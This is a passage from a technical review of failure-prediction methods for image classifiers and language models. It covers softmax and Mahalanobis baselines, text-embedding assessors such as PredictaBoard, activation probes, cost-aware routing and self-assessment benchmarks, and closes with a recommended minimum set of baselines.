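- In a new-class shift, the image belongs to none of the classes the classifier knows. It might show a related object or something entirely different, such as a house number given to a classifier of animals.

The tests covered small convolutional networks and a vision transformer, a larger network already trained on ImageNet. The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve, multiplied by 1,000, for the convolutional networks. Lower values are better.

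| Test images | Maximum softmax | Softmax with dropout | ConfidNet | DeepGamblers | DeVries and Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.62 | 5.23 | 5.32 | 5.39 | 5.22 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 72.7 | 89.8 | 91.3 |
| CIFAR-100, new subclasses | 230 | 217 | 232 | 376 | 241 |
| Wildlife | 62.3 | 52.6 | 143 | 101 | 95.8 |
| Wildlife, shifted | 69.5 | 65.9 | 144 | 88.8 | 100 |
| Tissue slides | 10.1 | 6.93 | 5.04 | 4.08 | 33.8 |
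| Tissue slides, shifted | 143 | 151 | 132 | 218 | 282 |

Jaeger and colleagues concluded that no published method beat the softmax baseline across a realistic range of failure sources. One of the two softmax scores was best or close to best on ordinary images and on every shift except new classes. The three trained methods were competitive on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset in this field, but fell well behind on the wildlife photographs.

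The conclusion describes the tests as a whole, and some results are exceptions. On ordinary tissue slides, ConfidNet and DeepGamblers had clearly lower areas than either softmax score, and ConfidNet's area was still lower than both on the shifted slides. The two softmax scores can also differ greatly. With the vision transformer on shifted tissue slides, the plain score had an area of 62.5 and the dropout version 304. A user has to choose one beforehand, so counting whichever did better makes the baseline look somewhat stronger than it would be in practice.

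The softmax score also needs enough numerical precision. With standard 32-bit numbers, the computer often rounded the vision transformer's probabilities on CIFAR-10 to exactly 1, so they could no longer be ranked against each other. Using 64-bit numbers raised the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.95 without changing any classifications. A new method could appear to beat the baseline by nine points just because of this rounding.

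### Outlier labels and failure labels

FD-Shifts also tests Jaeger and colleagues' objection to scoring predictors on an "outlier" label. Suppose a classifier gets 10 of 100 ordinary images wrong and 30 of 100 unusual ones. A detector that flags exactly the unusual images gets a perfect score on the outlier label, but as a failure predictor it misses 10 of the 40 errors and raises 70 false alarms.

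Outliers are also hard to define when the true class does not change. A slightly blurred photograph of a bear still shows a bear, and researchers could reasonably disagree about how much blur makes it an outlier. It is much clearer whether the classifier gets the photograph wrong.

New classes are different, because a classifier cannot be right about an image that belongs to none of its classes, so every such outlier is a failure. For this case, Jaeger and colleagues leave out of the test any ordinary images that the classifier gets wrong, so missing them doesn't affect a detector's score.

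The results match this distinction. With the vision transformer trained on house numbers, Mahalanobis distance did slightly better than maximum softmax probability when the new images were CIFAR-10 photographs, with an area of 48.8 against 52.7 (lower is better). On new subclasses of CIFAR-100, it did much worse, with an area of 158 against 70. A team that chose its failure predictor by the usual outlier test could therefore pick one that does much worse on unfamiliar examples of classes the system already knows.

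### Newer claims against the softmax baseline

Shin and Kim claim that their method, CANARY, improves on maximum softmax probability and almost never does worse. Their starting point is that a classifier such as ViT-B/16 represents each image with 768 internal features but reduces them to a single confidence value. For any given image, small changes to the features in 767 of the 768 independent directions have almost no effect on that value. Some of the information lost in this reduction might help identify confident mistakes.

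CANARY finds the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most, and removes those directions from the features. The removed directions mostly separate one class from another, which the softmax score already measures. For a new image, CANARY then measures the distance from its remaining features to those of the 100th-nearest correctly classified training image of the predicted class. If the classifier predicts "bear", a large distance means the image is unlike the training images of bears that it classified correctly.

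The distance and the softmax score are then each converted to a percentile among correctly classified validation images, giving s_r and s_m, and combined as

S = w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r

The weight w is chosen on ordinary validation images and ranges from 0.70 to 0.95, so the softmax score always counts for more.

Shin and Kim tested five ImageNet classifiers on 77 shifted image sets each. CANARY matched or beat the softmax score on excess risk-coverage area in 382 of the 385 combinations. But 75 of the 77 sets are artificial corruptions, the same 15 kinds at five intensities, so the combinations are less varied than their number implies. The improvements were also small: CANARY raised average AUROC from 0.8537 to 0.8545 for ViT-B/16 and from 0.8318 to 0.8406 for EfficientNet-B4, the weakest of the three classifiers for which they give detailed results.

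The gains were larger on natural shifts, such as unusual photographs and drawings of familiar objects, and for classifiers whose softmax score was poor. CANARY cannot detect a mistake if the image looks entirely typical of the wrong class. Another detector, fDBD, beat both CANARY and the softmax score on CIFAR-100 but usually lost to the softmax score on the ImageNet tests.

On newer classifiers, results for most of the 19 other methods confirm the finding of Jaeger and colleagues. For ViT-B/16, the standard Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.42, worse than chance. CANARY is therefore good evidence that the softmax score leaves out some useful information, and that the features these methods use contain little of it.

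Language models may leave more room for improvement. Bachar and colleagues combined output probabilities with the model's stated confidence and with flags for missing evidence or unclear rules. On a text dataset, the combination had a higher AUROC than any of the probability scores for all seven models tested. The gain was largest for GPT-4o-mini, from 0.84 to 0.93, and almost zero for GPT-4o. On videos, the combination's AUROC was higher for three models and lower for six. Each video test set had only 45 errors, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

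### Agreement among repeated samples

If a system's answers vary from run to run, a tester can ask the same question K times and use the share of answers that match the most common one as a confidence score. If seven answers out of ten are "B", the score is 0.7. This works even when a supplier doesn't provide token probabilities, and it extends to free text if a second model groups answers with the same meaning.

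The agreement score measures consistency, so a system that makes the same mistake ten times gets a perfect 1. When K is small, the score has few possible values, which produces many ties. It also multiplies the cost of running the system. Bachar and colleagues consider sampling methods expensive at the scale of content moderation and include none among their baselines. A method that beats agreement with the same number of runs can detect some consistent mistakes. A method that uses fewer runs is worthwhile even if it only matches agreement.

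FD-Shifts offers a rough comparison for image classifiers, because Monte Carlo dropout also runs a system many times. For the convolutional networks, mutual information, which measures how much the runs disagree, had a larger, and therefore worse, area than the softmax probability averaged over the same runs. This held on all six ordinary test sets (76.9 against 67.0 on CIFAR-100, for example). The result may not carry over to language models, because dropout changes the network itself, while sampling only varies the choice of tokens.

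### How other models do on the same question

Some questions are hard for almost every model, so a useful baseline is the share of other models that answer a question correctly. The records needed for this often already exist for public benchmarks. The PredictaBoard data alone covers 41 models on more than 11,000 questions. The clinic can't use this baseline on a new patient's question, because nobody knows the right answer yet, but researchers can use it to test whether a predictor has learned anything specific to the system it predicts. A predictor that adds information to the baseline has done so. Otherwise, it may only recognize difficult questions. Researchers also use comparisons across models to test self-knowledge for the same reason.

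The baseline could be strong, because models often make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Removing questions whose answers might have been in the training data made little difference. Part of the correlation may come from forecasting itself, since two forecasters who said 50% every time would have identical errors without sharing any misunderstanding. The correlation may be lower on exam questions, where a model that knows the answer can be certain of it.

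### A different model's guess

Another baseline is a second language model that sees the question and estimates how likely the system is to answer it correctly. This baseline needs no answer key. It can also serve as the outside observer that a predictor must beat to show that it has privileged access to the system. The second model needs the same training examples as the predictor, because otherwise it may do worse only because it had less information about the system.

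Language models have not been especially good at predicting whether another model will succeed. Pacchiardi and colleagues fine-tuned small language models for this task, but they performed worse than assessors based on text embeddings. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) tested a related task, predicting when people would change their minds about how an AI system would do on one question after seeing its answer to another. GPT-4, given ten examples, had an AUROC of 0.64. A regression that used only whether the answer was correct and whether the two questions came from the same task reached 0.69, and BERT, a much smaller language model trained on the survey data, reached 0.81.

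Once the system has answered, the second model can answer the question too, and a disagreement suggests that at least one of them is wrong. But if their errors are as closely related as in the forecasting study, they will often agree on the same wrong answer.

### Human forecasters

*A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023) is a game in which people estimate the probability that GPT-4, as it was at launch, will do each of 28 tasks correctly. The penalty for each estimate is the log loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the player gave to what happened. A player who says 90% loses 0.11 if GPT-4 succeeds and 2.30 if it fails. Always saying 50% gives a loss of 0.69 on every task.

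Carlini's results page lists other players' average loss on each task. The mean over the 28 tasks is about 1.40, twice the loss from always saying 50%. Players did better than that baseline on only two tasks, naming the capital of France and integrating by parts. Their highest average loss, 2.39, was on the task of drawing the word "hello" in text characters.

Players could have had some idea of what GPT-4 could do and still produced these figures, because log loss heavily penalizes confident errors. If nine players in ten gave 90% to the right outcome and the tenth gave it 0.1%, their average loss would be 0.79, worse than always saying 50%. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe people as only marginally better than random guessing in this game, which is compatible with a high loss if the players were also overconfident. The questions are also unusual, because Carlini asks visitors to suggest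 ones that reveal surprising strengths or weaknesses. People would probably do better on ordinary questions.

Vafa and colleagues studied how people generalize from one of a language model's answers to another. Survey respondents estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then revised their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 responses across 79 kinds of task and trained BERT to imitate the revisions. They then used BERT's simulated beliefs to estimate how well people would predict whether eight real models would answer correctly, weighting failures more heavily when the stakes were higher.

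When successes and failures had equal weight, the simulated beliefs matched GPT-4 better than any other model, with a score of 0.569. At the highest stakes, where a user would need to be 99% sure before relying on the model, GPT-4 had the lowest score, 0.379, but the other seven models scored between 0.381 and 0.392. A difference this small, from 500 sampled pairs of questions, is weak evidence that people misjudge stronger models more.

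Under the paper's formula, a constant forecast of a 50% chance that the model answers correctly would score exactly 0.5 at any stakes. The simulated beliefs were barely better than this for GPT-4 when the stakes were low and clearly worse for every model when they were high. At the highest stakes, nearly all the weight is on failures, so GPT-4's score of 0.379 means that the simulated people gave it about a 62% chance of being right on questions it got wrong. However, the simulated people are a model of survey responses, and a user with months of experience might do better.

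More recent studies have mostly compared how difficult people and models find the same questions. *SciPredict* (2026) asked models to predict the results of scientific experiments. The models were more accurate on questions that human experts rated as easier and more feasible, but the models' own ratings did not show this pattern. By contrast, *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that questions hard for students were often trivial for models. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) gives an example of a Japanese quiz question that was easier for people than for GPT-4o. The correct answer was "lantern", which 67% of people gave, but GPT-4o often said "torch".

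These findings are compatible if tasks are difficult for different reasons. A student may fail a question because they don't know a fact that any large model has memorized, whereas an experiment's result may be hard for both people and models to predict. Experts' ratings are therefore worth trying as a baseline in research tasks, but students' exam statistics are a poor substitute for other models' results.

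### The minimum set

A new paper that tests a failure predictor on a public benchmark needs at least the first four baselines in the table. Which of the others it needs depends on its claims.

| Baseline | When to report it | Error that leaving it out permits |
|---|---|---|
| Constant accuracy, measured on training records | Always | A predictor with no useful information looks good because the system rarely fails |
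| Subject and length | Always | Recognizing a hard subject passes for predicting individual failures |
| The system's output probability, at full numerical precision | Whenever it is available | A complicated method gets credit for information the system already provides |
| Other models' success on the same question | Whenever their results are available | Recognizing a hard question passes for knowing this system's weaknesses |
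| Agreement among samples, with the same number of runs | When the method runs the system repeatedly or output probabilities are unavailable | Extra computation passes for a better method |
| A different model's guess, with the same training examples | When the paper claims that a system has information about its own success | Information anyone could get from the question passes for self-knowledge |
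| Human forecasts | When the paper claims that people can or cannot anticipate the system's failures | The researchers' own intuition stands in for evidence about users |

If a new predictor learns from labelled failures, the baselines should have the same labels, at least for choosing their thresholds. The choice of threshold doesn't affect the AUROC of a single score such as maximum softmax probability, but it can greatly change costs and error rates. For example, a threshold chosen for one system may send far too many of another system's answers to a human.

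## How well can failures be predicted from the question alone?

Predictors that work before the system answers could save the clinic the cost of running it, but they have the least evidence. The simplest use only the question's text. Others have the system process the question, then use the probabilities it assigns to the question's tokens or the activations they produce.

### How to build an assessor

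To build an assessor, the clinic first runs its model on several thousand exam questions with known answers, using its everyday prompt and settings. It then records 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. The clinic needs plenty of both. Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025), in *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, had to leave out several models with fewer than two billion parameters because they got every test item wrong.

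The clinic then turns each question into a list of numbers x, usually a text embedding. A classifier learns to predict the 1s and 0s from these lists. Logistic regression, a common choice, multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results to a constant b and converts the total into a probability:

P(success | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w·x)))

A total of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, and a total of −1 gives 0.27. The fitting procedure searches for the weights that make these probabilities best match the records. If the model often failed on questions about drug interactions, the weights will tend to give such questions a low total.

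Finally, the clinic tests the assessor on graded questions that were not used to fit it. Otherwise, the clinic could mistake memorization of the training questions for an ability to predict failures on new ones.

### PredictaBoard

Pacchiardi and colleagues followed this procedure for their 41 language models. Three were versions of GPT-4o, and the other 38 were open models with 410 million to 95 billion parameters. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 11,383 multiple-choice questions in subjects such as law and engineering, many with ten options. A fixed random split divided the questions into training, validation and test sets.

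The researchers turned the questions into numbers in four ways: n-grams, OpenAI's embeddings, and two older methods, Word2Vec and FastText, which represent individual words. They paired each with three classifiers to get the 12 assessors for each model. Two were logistic regressions with different penalties on large weights, and the third was XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees.

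Most of the 492 pairs performed close to chance. The best few had AUROCs near 0.7 and scored near 0.15 on Winkler's score, on which a constant prediction scores 0. XGBoost did worse than logistic regression on Winkler's score, which indicates that its predictions were poorly calibrated.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also measured what share of questions each pair could accept within a fixed error tolerance. The most accurate model, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, got about 75% of the questions right. At a tolerance of 20%, the best pairs did well, since the assessor only had to raise accuracy from 75% to 80%. The accepted share fell drastically at a tolerance of 10% and was close to zero for every assessor at tolerances below 5%. The ranking of the pairs changed with the tolerance.

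A rough calculation shows why the share falls so fast. Suppose the system gets 75% of questions right, and the scores of its successes and failures follow two bell curves of equal width. The distance between the curves then determines both the AUROC and how many questions pass at each tolerance.

| Error tolerance | Questions accepted at AUROC 0.7 | Questions accepted at AUROC 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
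| 20% | 82% | 93% |
| 10% | 24% | 75% |
| 5% | 3% | 58% |
| 1% | under 0.01% | 22% |

Real scores won't follow these curves exactly, but an AUROC of 0.7 is of little use to a clinic that can tolerate only one error in twenty.

Pacchiardi and colleagues tested the assessors on unfamiliar questions by applying them, without retraining, to BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 5,761 questions that mostly test reasoning. The accepted shares, AUROC and Winkler's score were all lower than on MMLU-Pro, and calibration worsened most. The best pairs on MMLU-Pro were not the best on BIG-Bench Hard, partly because the GPT-4o models had no results on the new questions and could not be compared.

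### What the assessors learned

High AUROCs occurred only for accurate models. For the weakest models, no assessor did better than a constant prediction on Winkler's score, and the OpenAI embeddings did worse than simple word counts. Pacchiardi and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting, because the richer features gave the classifier more chances to find patterns that existed only in the training questions. Guessing may also contribute, since a model that picks at random among ten options gets about one question in ten right, and nothing in the text could reveal which ones.

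The researchers also looked at the most surprising outcomes for GPT-4o, using an assessor with OpenAI embeddings. Among the questions GPT-4o got right, the five with the lowest predicted chances of success, between 35% and 39%, were all long legal problems. The failures with the highest predicted chances of success were short and looked easy. One, at 97%, asked in what ratio a shop must buy two items to reach an average markup of 40%.

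Pacchiardi and colleagues attribute these failures to the model because the assessor's estimates were reasonable. That is fair for each question separately, but an assessor that had learned little beyond length and subject would produce the same two lists. PredictaBoard has no baseline that uses only those two features, so it can't show how much the embeddings add to them.

### How predictable the system finds the question

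A language model assigns a probability to every token it reads or writes. The surprisal of a token is −log₂ of its probability given the preceding text, so a token with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Mi and colleagues reasoned that when parts of a sentence have high surprisal, the model may be misreading it and so may be about to answer wrongly.

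They tested this on five datasets of figurative language, where a model must decide, for example, whether someone who "spilled the beans" revealed a secret or dropped some food. Besides surprisal, they computed the model's uncertainty about each next token and how much each token helps to predict the one after it. A fourth measure adds a penalty to surprisal when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. They took the average and maximum of each measure over the sentence, then trained a logistic regression or a small neural network to predict errors from them.

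Mi and colleagues reported F1, which combines precision with recall, the share of all errors that the predictor catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On a dataset of idioms, the neural network predicted the errors of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, with an F1 of 41 out of 100. It got 0 with each of three simpler likelihood measures. Adding measurements from the idiom itself raised F1 to 50, but somebody has to mark where the idiom is. On a test of metonymy (such as "glass" for the wine in it), the network's F1 for the errors of Qwen2.5-14B, an Alibaba model, was 34 without the added measurements, 40 with them, and again 0 with the simpler measures.

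These gains are hard to interpret because F1 depends on the threshold and on how often the system fails. A predictor that ranks errors reasonably well can still score 0 if it catches none at its threshold, which easily happens when errors are rare. A predictor that flags every input has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the error rate e, so its F1 is 2e/(1 + e). On the metonymy test, every simple baseline and the new sentence-level features scored 98.9 for Llama-3.2-1B. Flagging every sentence would give the same score if the model failed on 97.8% of them.

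The token probabilities therefore seem to help somewhat in predicting larger models' errors, but for the smallest models they add little to the baselines. Without AUROCs, we cannot tell whether this method ranks failures better than an assessor does. The method also requires access to the probabilities the system assigns to the tokens in its prompt.

### Ratings of what a question demands

The individual numbers in a text embedding have no obvious meaning, so they don't show why an assessor that uses them predicts a failure. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) describe each question by what a solver needs to answer it. They wrote 18 rubrics for demands such as reasoning and domain knowledge, and used language models to rate questions on each one. The collection of rated questions has 16,108 questions from 63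 tasks in 20 benchmarks, according to its project page, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*.

An assessor can then learn from the 18 ratings instead of an embedding. Suppose the clinic's model usually succeeds on questions that demand specialist knowledge but fails on those that demand several steps of reasoning. The assessor would give a high score to a question about a rare drug's usual dose and a low score to one about how three drugs interact in a patient with kidney disease. The doctor who receives the second question could also see which demand led to the low score.

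The ratings use the same scales for every benchmark, so an assessor trained on legal questions can at least apply what it has learned to medical ones. Microsoft's *Predicting and explaining AI model performance* presents predicting performance on unfamiliar tasks as a main purpose of the method. The ratings also don't depend on the system, so researchers can reuse them for every new model. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses them as features for assessors that predict risk before a model generates anything.

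However, the clinic would have to get ratings for each new question before deciding whether to run its model. The assessor must also give the same score to any two questions with the same 18 ratings, even if the model has memorized the fact needed to answer one and was never trained on the fact needed to answer the other.

### Reading the system's activations

A linear probe can use information about the particular system that the text of the question doesn't contain. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, built one of the simplest kinds. They gave a model a question and recorded h, the list of activations in one layer at the question's last token. They then let the model answer, with randomness set to zero, and graded the answer. After doing this for many questions, they averaged the activations for successes and failures separately, which gave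 two points, μ₁ and μ₀. The direction from failure to success is

w = μ₁ − μ₀

and the score of a new question is its position along that direction, measured from the midpoint μ between the two averages:

score(h) = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖

Suppose a layer had only two activations, averaging (4, 3) for successes and (1, −1) for failures. Then w is (3, 4), its length ‖w‖ is 5 and the midpoint is (2.5, 1). A question with activations (4, 2) scores (1.5 × 3 + 1 × 4)/5 = 1.7, on the success side, and one with (2, 0) scores −1.1, on the failure side. Real models have thousands of activations per layer, but the arithmetic is the same. The score can rank questions, but it isn't a probability.

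The researchers applied this to six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They used 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia, to choose the layer for each model. Early layers predicted poorly, and the best layer was usually in the second half of the network. They then trained the probe on other TriviaQA questions and tested it on five other sets of questions. For comparison, they trained assessors on the same TriviaQA questions as the probe, using OpenAI's embeddings and logistic regression.

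The table gives the AUROC averaged over the six models.

| Test questions | Text-based assessor | Activation probe | Models for which the probe was better |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1 of 6 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.66 | 0.75 | 6 of 6 |
| Countries of cities | 0.68 | 0.84 | 6 of 6 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.44 | 0.83 | 6 of 6 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.61 | 0.66 | 5 of 6 |
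| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 0.57 | 0.56 | 2 of 6 |

The assessor usually did better than the probe on the kind of question it had trained on, but the probe was almost always better on the other factual questions and on simple arithmetic. The assessor's AUROC on arithmetic was below 0.5 for five of the six models, which means its ranking was worse than chance.

Neither method could predict success on GSM8K, whose problems take several steps of calculation. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that recalling a fact and working through a calculation correspond to different directions in the activations. They also found that most of the directions learned from the smaller datasets were nearly at right angles to each other, which suggests that some reflect features of the dataset rather than a general sign of success.

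The probe was already reliable with 160 training questions, and with 2,560 it matched the result from all 48,540. Its ranking also looks sensible on individual questions. For Mistral 7B, the correct birth years with the highest scores included Darwin's and Einstein's.

Some models replied "I don't know" to certain questions, and these cases had the lowest scores. The researchers counted such replies as failures, so part of the probe's success comes from predicting "I don't know" replies, which a clinic would notice without the probe.

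### Probes for mathematics and code

Lugoloobi and colleagues got better results on mathematics by training probes on it. They fitted the weights with logistic regression instead of subtracting averages, and used validation questions to choose the layer, the penalty strength and which of the prompt's last tokens to read. Their baselines were a question's length and TF-IDF, which counts words and gives more weight to those that few other questions contain.

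Their most reliable test is MATH, a set of competition problems, because it has 5,000 test questions. When the system's answer was the majority vote of five attempts, the probes had AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.85 for two Qwen models specialized in mathematics, compared with 0.77 and 0.76 for TF-IDF and 0.70 and 0.68 for length. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the probe's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.86, depending on how much reasoning the model did before answering, while TF-IDF's was 0.77 or 0.78. On programming problems, the probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.67 to 0.91, and the two highest were for models that solved only about 15% of the problems.

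Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that probes become less reliable as a model reasons for longer. Averaged over three mathematics benchmarks, the AUROC for GPT-OSS-20B fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort. Most of that fall comes from AIME 2025, where the model solved 28 of the 30 problems at high effort, so the AUROC depends on just two failures. Without AIME, the average falls from 0.81 to 0.77. The AUROC did not fall on MATH, but it fell from 0.79 to 0.69 on a set of 2,975 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions. Longer reasoning therefore probably makes failures harder to predict on some kinds of problem, but by less than the three-benchmark average suggests.

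The competition problems also have difficulty ratings based on school students' results. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained one probe on the model's activations to predict these ratings and another to predict the model's success rate. They measured each probe with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order is perfect and 0 if it is unrelated to the true order. The correlations were 0.83 to 0.87 for the students' difficulty ratings but only 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's success rate.

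The models therefore seem to represent what students find hard more clearly than what the models themselves get wrong. Measurement may explain some of the gap. With five attempts per problem, GPT-OSS-20B's estimated success rate could take only six values, and at high effort a large share of the problems would tie at or near the top. The students' ratings came from far more data. Even so, the probe for the model's success predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than the students' ratings did, so the activations contain more specific information than general difficulty.

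Transfer between mathematics benchmarks was uneven. Probes trained on MATH and tested on GSM8K had AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.73 for six of the seven systems and 0.52 for the seventh, a Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Probes trained on GSM8K and tested on MATH had AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.80. Results on AIME are too noisy to add much. For example, one probe's AUROC of 1.000 came from a model that solved a single problem. Probes trained on trivia had AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.60 on GSM8K. Training on related problems therefore seems to help, although the two papers tested different models and fitted their probes differently.

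### Is it better to use the text or the activations?

The papers don't give one answer, because each compares activations with a different text-based predictor. *No Answer Needed* uses the same training and test questions for its activation probe and its text-based assessor, but fits them differently. The probe subtracts two averages of the activations, while the assessor fits a weight to each of the 3,072 numbers in a question's embedding, so it can pick up more patterns that exist only in trivia. Some of the probe's advantage on new subjects may therefore come from its simpler fitting method. Subtracting averages of the embeddings too would test this.

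Lugoloobi and colleagues used logistic regression for both their probes and TF-IDF, which makes the comparison fairer. But TF-IDF represents questions poorly because it ignores word order and treats synonyms as unrelated. An assessor with good embeddings might close some of the six-to-eight-point gap on MATH.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* shows how a weak baseline can make a probe look more useful than it is. Surface features of the text had an AUROC of 0.515, and adding the model's activations raised it by 0.243, but the probe did only about as well as a model fine-tuned to make the same prediction from the text. The probe also used activations from 48 tokens into the model's reasoning, not from straight after the question.

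Prompt length needs particular care because activations can reveal it. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) found that prompt length alone predicted a model's success at programming better than chance. The study therefore fitted a straight line predicting each of 2,560 activations from prompt length, subtracted it, and trained a second probe on what remained. This removes only the linear effect of length, so the second probe could still use a nonlinear one.

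*Masked by Consensus* (2026) proposes a stricter comparison. It trains one probe on the activations of the model that will answer and another on those of a different model reading the same question. Both probes then predict whether the first model will succeed. The result would be evidence of privileged access only if the first probe predicted better.

Neither *No Answer Needed* nor Lugoloobi and colleagues compare their probes with the probability the system assigns to its own answer, which is often the strongest simple baseline when the clinic can afford to run the model. Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2024) made this comparison for a related method in *Attention Satisfies*. They tested Meta's Llama-2 models on more than 40,000 factual prompts, such as requests for a basketball player's year of birth. Their predictor used only the model's attention to the tokens that determine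 the answer, in this example the player's name. Attention is the weight the model gives to earlier tokens as it processes later ones.

The attention predictor was about as good as the model's output probability, though usually slightly worse. Combining the two gave the best results in most cases, so each contained some information the other lacked. For the two smaller models, it could also stop the computation partway, which saved about half the time spent on failures for most datasets.

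Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tested a baseline that needs only the text and an outside source. It uses the player's fame, measured by the number of links on the player's Wikidata page. Llama-2 7B gave the correct birth year for 11% of the least famous players and 90% of the most famous, so a predictor can learn a lot from a name. The attention predictor still did better than fame alone.

Comparing PredictaBoard's assessors with the probes would not settle the matter either, because it would mix the effect of the features with that of the questions. PredictaBoard's best AUROCs were near 0.7, while the assessors in *No Answer Needed* reached 0.76 to 0.85 on TriviaQA with the same OpenAI embeddings and the same type of classifier. TriviaQA offered several times as many training questions, and its free-form answers are hard to get right by guessing.

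### Routing questions between models

A predictor that works before the answer can also choose which model to run. The router that Lugoloobi and colleagues built estimates pᵢ, each model's chance of success, and scales the models' average costs to values cᵢ between 0 and 1. It then chooses the model with the highest value of

pᵢ − λcᵢ

where λ sets how much cost matters. Suppose a cheap model has a 70% chance of success and a cost of 0.1, and an expensive one has a 90% chance and a cost of 1. With λ at 0.2, their values are 0.68 and 0.70, so the router picks the expensive model. With λ at 0.4, the values are 0.66 and 0.50, and it picks the cheap one. The researchers first used validation questions to rescale the probes' scores into probabilities.

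They tested the router with two 7-billion-parameter models and with GPT-OSS-20B at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The table gives some of the results for the 5,000 MATH problems.

| Way of choosing the model | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| Always GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 91.4% | $11.78 |
| Random choice | 88.9% | $15.43 |
| Router, λ = 0.2 | 91.7% | $10.35 |
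| Router, λ = 0 | 93.0% | $28.37 |
| Perfect knowledge of which models will succeed | 95.7% | $6.37 |

The advertised saving of 70% is relative to GPT-OSS-20B at high effort. With λ at 0.1, the router got 92.1% right for $12.56, including the cost of having every model read each question. But always using medium effort would have saved 71% and lost only 0.6 percentage points of accuracy. The router at λ = 0.2 costs 12% less than always using medium effort and gets 15 more problems right out of 5,000.

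The benefit varied by benchmark. On GSM8K, the smaller mathematics model alone answered 94.5% of the problems correctly for $0.43, and matching that accuracy with the router cost $0.47. On AIME 2025, the router matched the best model's 28 correct answers out of 30 at about 35% lower cost, but each problem on that benchmark is worth more than three percentage points of accuracy.

The researchers also tried routing by agreement among five answers from each model. This reached 92.4% on MATH but cost $77.88, because every model had to answer every question before the router could choose. With perfect predictions, a router could get 95.7% right for less than a tenth of that cost, so better predictions could still save a lot of money.

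## Do models know when they will fail?

The clinic could ask the model how likely it is to answer a question correctly, instead of building a separate predictor. Some models give useful estimates, particularly after training. But these estimates may not use information that only the model has, because another model might make equally good estimates by judging how hard the question looks.

### P(True) and P(IK)

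Kadavath and colleagues studied two such estimates, P(True) and P(IK), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), and later papers still use these names. P(True) is the probability the model gives to the token "true" (or "yes" in some papers) when asked whether a proposed answer to a question is correct. It is a form of after-the-fact confidence. P(IK), short for "I know", is in-advance confidence, which the model gives from the question alone.

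Training a model to output P(IK) is much like building an assessor, except that the assessor starts as a copy of the system it predicts. Researchers add a small extra output to the network and adjust the weights until that output matches the model's record on the training questions. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) reports that Kadavath and colleagues got better results this way than by training the model to write its estimate as text.

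Pacchiardi and colleagues report that P(IK) was less reliable on new tasks, and later work suggests that a model's calibration can worsen on new tasks even when its ranking of answers does not. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B to judge answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and tested it on TriviaQA. It ranked answers about as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA itself, with an AUROC of 0.896 against 0.895. Its calibration error was much higher, at 0.105 against 0.023, but fell to 0.031 after the researchers rescaled its scores using 5% of the TriviaQA data.

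A model with no special training in self-assessment can also rank its answers much better in one subject than in another. In *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked two models how likely their finished answers were to be correct. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had an AUROC of 0.88 on competition mathematics but only 0.58 on biology questions that came with relevant evidence. Google's Gemma-4-31B had 0.80 on the mathematics and 0.86 on the biology, so each model assessed itself better in a different subject. The clinic would have to test its own model on its own kind of question.

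### Benchmarks of self-assessment

*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) reports eight experiments on 16 models, though not every experiment included every model. The first used 5,000 questions from eight subject areas and looked for signs of self-knowledge in the models' behavior. In separate conversations, a model could stake points on its answer, decline to answer, choose between an easy and a hard question, or pass the question to a tool or a person. It could also answer freely, and Wang then checked the answer for hedging words.

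The models' calibration errors ranged from 0.083 to 0.526. Their average Brier score was 0.315, which is worse than the 0.25 a model would get by always giving itself a 50% chance of being right. Their estimates could still have ranked questions better than chance.

Wang also asked the models to predict their success on 112 tasks that each combined two subjects. Every model had an average confidence above 0.73 and an accuracy below 0.54. The models may have been overconfident because they did not account for the higher chance of failure when a task has two parts. For example, a model with a 70% chance of success on each of two independent parts will get both right only 49% of the time.

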